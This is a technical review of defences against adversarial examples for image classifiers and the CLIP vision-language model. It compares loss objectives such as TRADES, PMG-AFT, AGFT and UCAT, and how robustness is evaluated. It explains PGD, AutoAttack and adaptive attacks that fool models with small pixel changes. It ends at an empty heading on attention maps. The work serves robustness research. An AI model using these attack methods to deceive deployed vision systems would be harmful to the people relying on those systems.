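# Surrogate and information-preserving objectives in defences against adversarial examples

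## Adversarial examples, defences and the measures they use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns images, where a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error and found that a barely visible one was enough. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) said such results suggested that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

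Many defences train the model further. Some train it only to give the right label under attack. Others, especially for models that connect images with text, also train it to keep some measurable internal quantity the same when an attacker alters the image. Researchers disagree about which quantity to choose, and the choice affects both how robust the model becomes and which other abilities it keeps.

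### The threat model and adversarial training

A claim of robustness means little until it states what the attacker may do. Researchers call that statement the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. Let a classifier produce scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for $K$ classes, and let it correctly assign image $x$ to class $c$. An image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

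$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition only requires $z$ to be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on the models discussed below takes $d$ to be the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to two steps. Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, commonly use 8/255. Tests on vision-language models tend to use budgets between 1/255 and 4/255, because these models fail at much smaller changes.

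The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. Papers report clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share classified correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack the threat model allows, since a better attack can only lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender would have to show that no attack succeeds.

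The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for $n$ training images takes this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_i$ is the true label of image $x_i$, and $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to that image, which must stay within the budget. $L$ is the training loss, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the inner problem could be solved exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model on the training images.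 In practice nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack, whose weaknesses carry over to the training.

Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same group with a stronger set of attacks and found a similar robust accuracy of 44.04%, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Most later defences keep the min-max formulation and change the loss $L$.

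### CLIP and the basic recipe for fine-tuning it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model. Its image encoder and text encoder turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to place each image's embedding close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch.

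That training yields a classifier for classes the model has never had as labels, which is what "zero-shot" means. The user writes one candidate text per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". With $\mathbf{r}_\theta(x)$ for the image embedding and $\mathbf{s}(t_j)$ for the embedding of text $t_j$, both scaled to length one, the model assigns class $j$ the probability

$$p_\theta(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{r}_\theta(x)^\top \mathbf{s}(t_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp\left(\mathbf{r}_\theta(x)^\top \mathbf{s}(t_k)/\tau\right)} .$$

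The inner product in the exponent is the cosine similarity of image and text, and $\tau$ is a fixed number called the temperature. The similarities divided by $\tau$ are the logits, the class scores that the formula turns into probabilities. A small temperature magnifies differences in similarity. At $\tau = 0.01$, a text whose cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable.

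The candidate texts therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image embedding, and a new list of texts gives a new classifier. This complicates defence because the embedding has to stay useful for lists of classes that nobody anticipated during training.

Without a defence, CLIP has almost no robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 65.60% over 16 datasets and a mean robust accuracy of 0.35% at a budget of 2/255. Half that budget does nearly as much damage, since the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists a fall from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds at 1/255.

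Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed the remedy on which most later methods build. Their method, TeCoA, is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model on adversarial examples. It attacks each training image, compares the result with the candidate texts, and applies cross-entropy to the similarities:

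$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i\right),$$

where $x_i+\delta_i$ is the attacked version of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the number of the candidate text that describes it. The attack maximises this loss and the training minimises it by changing the image encoder; the text encoder stays as it was. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

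TeCoA originally used a mild two-step attack at 1/255 and trained for ten passes through the data. Waseda and colleagues (2025) report in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* that a later group got better results with a ten-step attack, a different optimiser and only two passes. Papers differ in which version they compare against, so two results labelled TeCoA may come from different recipes.

In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, TeCoA at 2/255 raised mean robust accuracy from 0.35% to 26.33% but cut mean clean accuracy from 65.60% to 49.20%. Clean accuracy fell by about six points on ImageNet, the source of the training images, and from 83.51% to 41.83% on a dataset of food photographs. A loss based only on correct labels for the training classes does not directly limit changes to the rest of CLIP's knowledge, which is the main reason for adding a second objective.

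### How researchers test a defence

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from a random point within the budget, it repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn} \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. With restarts, the tester runs the attack from several random starting points and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds.

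PGD can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Croce and Hein blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the model's decisions. An objective that acts on the logits can therefore make a defence look robust by accident if it changes their scale.

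Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes with high scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary to a wrong class, again for nine classes.
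- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13. Much of the drop came from using a variety of losses. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. Papers on CLIP often use a reduced version of the set. For instance, the robust accuracies of Cui and colleagues quoted above come from the two APGD attacks at 20 steps each.

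Gradient obfuscation occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues traced it to operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018 and found the effect in seven, of which they broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on gradient obfuscation.

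They also listed five warning signs, any of which suggests that the attack has gone wrong: one-step attacks beat iterative ones; black-box attacks beat white-box ones; attacks with no budget limit still fail on some images, though they should be able to fool any classifier; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; and a larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate.

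The absence of the five signs is weaker evidence against gradient obfuscation than many authors assumed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that shows none of them. The defence adds learned noise to a network's weights, which raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60% on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the same network without the defence.

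Averaging the noise away is a simple adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed against the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence depended on, and wrote a loss for which a higher value meant a stronger attack. Their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that the process cannot be automated. One of their techniques is directly relevant to defences that protect embeddings. The attacker picks an image of another class and alters the input until its internal representation matches that image's, rather than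 attacking the label.

Some recent defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and correct each input at test time. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, report robust accuracy of about 60% over 12 datasets at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. The attacks target CLIP without the correction, so this result measures how well the correction repairs attacks designed for a different system. The constant accuracy across budgets is not evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the correction. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tests its test-time defence with a harder attack, in which PGD maximises the loss of the whole pipeline, averaged over the corrected views of the image. A fine-tuned model has no correction stage, so PGD already attacks the complete defence, although the choice of loss can still make the attack too weak.

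### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The information-based defences borrow their vocabulary from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the label has an entropy of one bit.

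The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on a clean image, and 0.6 and 0.4 after an attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is 0.33 bits when weighted by the clean probabilities and 0.45 bits when weighted by the attacked ones. Because the measure is not symmetric, a defence that uses it has to specify the order of the two distributions.

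Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$ and a representation $Z$,

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y,Z) \,\|\, P(Y)P(Z)\big),$$

where $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $Z$ is known. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Take the cats and dogs again, and let $Z$ have only two values, which a fixed rule reads as "cat" and "dog", with errors equally common for both animals.

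| Condition | Accuracy of the fixed rule | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Attack that blurs the classes | 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Attack that swaps the classes | 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |

In the last row, the attack has ruined the classifier, yet $Z$ contains as much information about the label as before, because anyone who knew of the swap could reverse it. Mutual information measures how well a representation distinguishes the classes, regardless of which value stands for which class. CLIP, however, uses its candidate texts to assign embeddings to classes in one fixed way. Mutual information is also a property of a whole distribution of images and labels, so a single image has no mutual information of its own, although it has a label, a set of logits and an embedding.

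One theorem limits what any representation can hold. If $Z$ depends on the label only through the image $X$, as it does when a network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

By the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information about the label but cannot add any, so a later layer cannot recover what an earlier one has discarded. PGD uses the true label to choose its change, so the attacked image depends on the label directly as well as through the clean image. The inequality still holds between the attacked image and its embedding, but it does not guarantee that the attacked image carries less information about the label than the clean one did. This matters for attacks that swap classes.

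### What a defence can hold steady

A defender wants the meaning of an image to survive an attack, but meaning cannot be measured directly, so the designer of a training loss has to choose a measurable stand-in. A surrogate objective is a loss that keeps this stand-in steady under attack. Its target usually comes from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the original CLIP from before fine-tuning. Semantic drift is a shift away from the reference model's representation of a clean image that changes what the representation means.

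Three surrogate objectives are the most common in work on CLIP. Logit matching keeps the scores or probabilities over the candidate texts close to those of the reference. Attention matching keeps the attention map, a grid showing how strongly each part of the image contributes to the match with a text, close to the map for the clean image. Embedding matching keeps the image vector close to the original, without using any texts.

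Information-preserving objectives are instead based on mutual information. Some train the representation to keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input; others train it to keep information about the clean image. In principle, the representation can then change in any way that loses no relevant information, which no matching loss allows. But the mutual information of a high-dimensional embedding cannot be computed exactly during training, so designers use a bound or an estimate. CLIP's pre-training loss, which trains the model to pick each image's true text out of a batch, has the form of one such bound, and it works by comparing embeddings. It is therefore an open question whether an information objective, once implemented as a loss, still differs in kind from the matching it was meant to replace.

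## Matching logits and predicted probabilities

Before CLIP, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed holding logits steady under attack in ordinary image classifiers and reported a large gain on ImageNet. Two groups re-tested the defence within the year and found that most of the gain disappeared. Later methods compare probabilities rather than raw logits.

### Adversarial logit pairing and its re-tests

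Kannan and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the loss of adversarial training tells the model that the attacked image resembles its own original more than it resembles any other image of the class. They added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with attacked versions $\tilde{x}_i$, the loss is

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

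$J$ is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images, $f$ returns the logits, $D$ is an $L^2$ loss, which depends on the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, the paper reports 27.9% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning each was designed to make the model predict one particular wrong class.

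In the same paper, the penalty also seemed to work when it compared two random clean images, usually of different classes, a variant called clean logit pairing. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, just penalising large logits ("logit squeezing") did even better. These results look suspicious in hindsight because neither variant trains on attacked images, and it is hard to see how a model could learn from either to preserve an image's meaning under attack.

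Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model released with the published code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images sometimes showed a bumpier surface than that of an undefended model, with the loss reduced close to the image. Gradient attacks needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but only casts doubt on the published figure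 of 27.9%.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three variants on three datasets. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then restarted the attack up to 10,000 times per image on MNIST and 100 times on the other two datasets. The first row below compares the original claim with the figure from Engstrom and colleagues, and the other rows come from Mosbach and colleagues.

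| Model | Data and budget | Milder attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255 | 27.9% (claimed) | 0.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released model | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, half of each batch attacked | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 95.6% | 88.2% |
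| The same with adversarial logit pairing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 97.2% | 89.9% |

Restarts caused much of the drop in accuracy. Larger and more numerous steps reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts accounted for the rest of the drop. Restarts helped because, for some images, only a few starting points led the attack to a high loss. A black-box attack had reduced the same model's accuracy to 54.1%, well below the result of default PGD, which was a warning sign. Neither re-test needed a new loss function, because ordinary PGD was enough once the testers ran it properly.

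Adding pairing to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST (in the table above) and by about three points on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, pairing raised the robust accuracy of a model trained only on attacked images by 0.2 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether these gains were real or came from a more distorted loss surface.

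### What logit distance misses

Distance between logits is a poor measure of change in a prediction. With two classes, the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) are 14.1 apart, yet both give probabilities of 88% and 12%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the two classes' logits. The logits (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) are only 0.14 apart, but they favour different classes. A penalty on logit distance would therefore fall almost entirely on the first change, which doesn't affect the prediction.

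KL divergence between the probabilities solves the first problem, since it is zero for (2, 0) and (12, 10), but it does not solve the second. Going from (1.0, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) changes the predicted class but gives a divergence of only 0.005 nats. Going from (4, 0) to (2, 0) lowers the model's confidence in the same class from 98% to 88% and gives a divergence of 0.073 nats, about fifteen times as much. This is why most methods that match probabilities keep a separate term for the correct label.

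### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at probability matching from theory. They split the robust error into two parts: the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term explicitly as a KL divergence, which gives

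$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second term pulls the prediction for the attacked image $x'$ towards the prediction for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues allow either order of the two distributions. The second term does not use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

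The inner maximisation works much like PGD but maximises the divergence instead of the label loss. It cannot start at the clean image, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise first, takes gradient steps from there, and then updates the weights using both terms. The second term is divided by $\lambda$, so a larger $1/\lambda$ increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy. With a small network on CIFAR-10, increasing $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

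With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, compared with 47.04% for standard adversarial training. Using 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy only to 56.43%. This is reassuring but not decisive, because much of the drop in logit squeezing's robust accuracy came from restarts. An entry built on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the five best attack entries attacked each model using only its output labels.

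TRADES differs from logit pairing in its distance measure and its attack, and the difference in attack probably matters more. Logit pairing generates attacked images using the label loss but penalises the logit distance. If the attack fails to find a harmful change, the penalty is small, so a model can lower the penalty by making the attack fail. In TRADES, the attack searches for the change that maximises the penalty.

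Some results from Mosbach and colleagues point the same way. They trained models with a label loss on clean images only, so the pairing penalty was the sole defence. On MNIST, where the training attack was untargeted, such a model kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about as much as adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, where the training attack targeted the least likely class, accuracy fell to 0.8%. The pairing penalty used the same distance on both datasets, but the defence was weaker where the training attack had the narrower aim. The datasets also differ, so this is only suggestive.

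KL divergence has its own drawback when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) observes that the divergence sums over every class and that the many classes with small probabilities dominate it. The paper proposes a contrastive loss on feature vectors instead. The drawback also applies to fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, which involves 1,000 candidate texts.

### PMG-AFT: matching a frozen CLIP

TRADES takes its target from the model's own prediction for the clean image, and that prediction can change as training proceeds. With CLIP, the frozen reference model can supply a fixed target instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, combined both ideas in a method called PMG-AFT. With $p_0$ for the frozen model's probabilities over the candidate texts and $p_\theta$ for those of the model in training, its loss is

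$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_0(x')\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is TeCoA's label loss on the attacked image, and the training attack maximises only this term. In the second term, the frozen model receives the attacked image rather than the clean one. The original CLIP is an odd choice of teacher here because it has almost no robustness, but the attack targets the model being trained, so it may not fool the frozen copy as badly. The third term resembles the TRADES penalty.

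The paper's ablation, which adds the terms one at a time, suggests that the divergence from the frozen model mainly preserves CLIP's existing knowledge, while the divergence between the model's own clean and attacked predictions accounts for most of the robustness gained over TeCoA. On average across Tiny ImageNet (used for fine-tuning) and 15 other datasets, TeCoA alone had a clean accuracy of 46.99% and a robust accuracy of 26.96% under PGD-10 at 1/255. Adding the frozen-model term raised clean accuracy by more than 11 points but robust accuracy by only 1.5. Adding the second divergence raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

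Wang and colleagues also compared ways of measuring the distance between outputs. KL divergence gave 31.95% robust accuracy. Straight-line distance gave 27.23%, hardly better than TeCoA without any matching, and clean accuracy dropped from 55.71% to 48.21%. This is the most direct evidence in the CLIP literature for preferring probabilities to raw distances, but it comes from one training recipe.

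Accuracy fell sharply under stronger attacks. PMG-AFT dropped from 31.95% under PGD-10 to 17.91% under AutoAttack, and TeCoA from 26.96% to 10.33%. The PGD-10 test must have been mild, because even undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under it, compared with 1.74% under AutoAttack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the evaluation and found that PMG-AFT had 31.63% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, 22.25% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 17.88% under AutoAttack. Instead of cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss that aims to raise the score of the best wrong class above that of the true class. Testers had needed more steps and restarts to reduce the accuracy of logit pairing, but for PMG-AFT extra steps made almost no difference, while changing the loss lowered accuracy by about nine points.

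### AGFT: soft targets and their temperature

Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, dropped the true label altogether. AGFT gives the frozen model the clean image, takes its probabilities over all candidate texts, and trains the new model to reproduce them on the attacked image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AGFT}} = -\sum_{j} q(j \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(j \mid x'), \qquad q(j \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\gamma\, \frac{\cos_0(x, t_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

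$\cos_0(x, t_j)$ is the frozen model's cosine similarity between image $x$ and text $t_j$. The target $q$ is called soft because it spreads probability over several texts. For a picture of a wolf, it may put some weight on "dog", where a hard label would put none. The cross-entropy of $p_\theta$ against $q$ equals the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ plus the entropy of $q$. That entropy is constant because the model that produces $q$ is frozen, so AGFT matches probabilities by minimising the KL divergence with the target as its first argument. Its training attack maximises the same loss, as in TRADES.

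Without labels, the model also learns CLIP's mistakes. On ImageNet, the training set, AGFT's clean accuracy is 60.11%, close to the original CLIP's 59.53% and below TeCoA's 63.50%. But averaged over the other 14 datasets, AGFT's clean accuracy is about 61.4%, compared with about 56.5% for TeCoA. Training with a frozen teacher instead of labels seems to reduce clean accuracy on the training classes but improve it on other datasets.

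The paper calls the factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, distribution consistency calibration. Cui and colleagues argue that CLIP's probabilities combine the relative similarity of an image to the various texts with an overall level of confidence. They want to keep only the first, since a robust model has smaller similarities. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and $1/\tau$ is 180. The target therefore multiplies the frozen model's similarities by 72, compared with 100 in the original CLIP, while the model in training multiplies its own by 180. The model in training can then reproduce the target with gaps between similarities only 0.4 times as large as the frozen model's.

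The paper's measurements closely match this arithmetic. On clean images, the gap between the best and average text similarities is 0.075 in the original CLIP and 0.029 after AGFT, a ratio of 0.39. The best similarity also fell, from 0.29 to 0.18. The loss does not penalise this fall if the similarities to all candidate texts drop together, just as it treats the logits (12, 10) and (2, 0) as the same prediction.

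At a budget of 1/255, AGFT reached 46.57% mean robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 61.35% clean accuracy, compared with 41.66% and 59.23% for PMG-AFT and 38.51% and 56.93% for TeCoA. Most of the gain comes from the soft targets, since AGFT already reached 45.07% and 60.97% with $\gamma = 1$ and CLIP's usual temperature. Calibration and retuning added 1.5 points to robust accuracy and 0.4 to clean accuracy. Too small a $\gamma$ reduces robust accuracy, which dropped to 33.29% at $\gamma = 0.2$ with the usual temperature.

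AGFT's lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 4.9 points under PGD to 2.5 under C&W and 2.7 under AutoAttack, of which Cui and colleagues used only the two APGD attacks. AGFT loses almost four points between PGD and AutoAttack, while the other methods lose about one to one and a half, so the PGD figures overstate its advantage. The flattened scores may explain this difference. When many classes have similar probabilities, an attack on the cross-entropy may push the image away from the true class in general, whereas C&W targets the closest competing class.

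In this comparison, PMG-AFT fell only from 41.66% to 40.09%, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a 14-point drop. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet rather than Tiny ImageNet, used a lower learning rate, and evaluated it with the reduced version of AutoAttack. The PMG-AFT objective therefore does not always produce a large drop.

### Confidence-aware weighting

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, kept the label loss and changed how much each image counts in the matching. Their matching term is

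$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - p_\theta(y_i \mid x'_i)\big)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x'_i) \,\|\, p_0(x_i)\big).$$

An image has a weight of 0.1 if the model still gives its true class a probability of 0.9 under attack, and 0.8 if that probability has fallen to 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on images whose classification the attack has changed or nearly changed. The training target is the frozen model's prediction for the clean image. A further term keeps the image features of the fine-tuned and frozen encoders close on attacked images, so the method matches both probabilities and embeddings.

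The attacked prediction comes first in the divergence, and the paper argues for this order. Suppose the frozen model gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and an attack changes them to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.57 nats with the attacked prediction first and 0.62 with the clean one first. The first order heavily penalises a shift of probability to classes that the clean prediction almost ruled out, as happens in a successful attack. The practical benefit is less clear. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, where the matching term had no confidence weights, robust accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between the two orders. AGFT also does well with the opposite order.

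After fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, the method had a mean robust accuracy of 34.91% under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 33.20% for PMG-AFT, and 33.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 31.55%. Its clean accuracy was 53.75%, compared with 47.28% for PMG-AFT. The baseline figures were taken from an earlier paper and not rerun. When averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, the method's lead in robust accuracy fell to about a quarter of a percentage point.

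In the ablation, adding the weighted divergence to the label loss raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding the feature term raised it by another 1.3. The ablation has no version with an unweighted divergence, so it cannot separate the effect of the confidence weights, the paper's main idea, from that of ordinary probability matching. The authors state that they did not try adaptive attacks.

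### Confidence under attack

Lu and colleagues often found that undefended CLIP could be less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. They saw this on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 and on several other datasets. An attack that drives the true class's probability towards zero can continue past the point where the model is unsure and end with most of the probability on one wrong text. A user who relied on low confidence to detect attacks would miss such cases.

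Lu and colleagues argue that matching softmax probabilities cannot fully correct this, because the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Their method, UCAT, converts each similarity into an amount of evidence for a class:

$$\alpha_k(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x, t_k) + 1}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \tau' = 0.07 .$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Their ratios determine the expected probabilities, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated around them. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, going from logits (2, 0) to (12, 10) raises both cosine similarities by 0.1. The ratio of the two $\alpha_k$ stays the same, but their sum grows by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.07}$, or about four. UCAT adds a KL divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and clean images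 to the label loss, so it penalises this change in the sum, which probability matching does not.

In the paper's ablation, the label loss alone gave 43.83% clean accuracy and 28.74% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Matching softmax probabilities raised these to at most 45.05% and 29.13%, and matching the Dirichlet distributions raised them to 54.17% and 30.58%. The order of the distributions in the divergence hardly mattered for softmax probabilities, but it mattered a great deal for the Dirichlet distributions, where putting the clean distribution first gave only 36.72% and 24.36%.

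These results do not settle whether a defence should preserve the size of the logits. AGFT discards it by design and still has the highest clean and robust accuracy in its own comparison. Both AGFT and PMG-AFT also gained far more from probability matching than the ablation by Lu and colleagues would suggest. The case for preserving logit size is stronger where confidence matters. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, UCAT's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the confidence of the existing defences in the comparison matched theirs.

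UCAT also did badly on two datasets of images unlike ordinary photographs. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 2.26% on satellite images, compared with 11.42% for TeCoA, and 29.51% on microscope images of tissue, compared with 46.79% for TeCoA. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the original CLIP, whose clean predictions on such images are poor and highly uncertain, so matching them is of little use.

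## Matching attention maps

Logits give one number per class and do not show which part of the image each number came from. Attention matching penalises changes in the attention map under attack, to encourage the model to keep using the same parts of the image. Researchers got the idea after plotting the attention maps of an image and its attacked version side by side and seeing that the bright region had often moved off the object.

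### Computing an attention map

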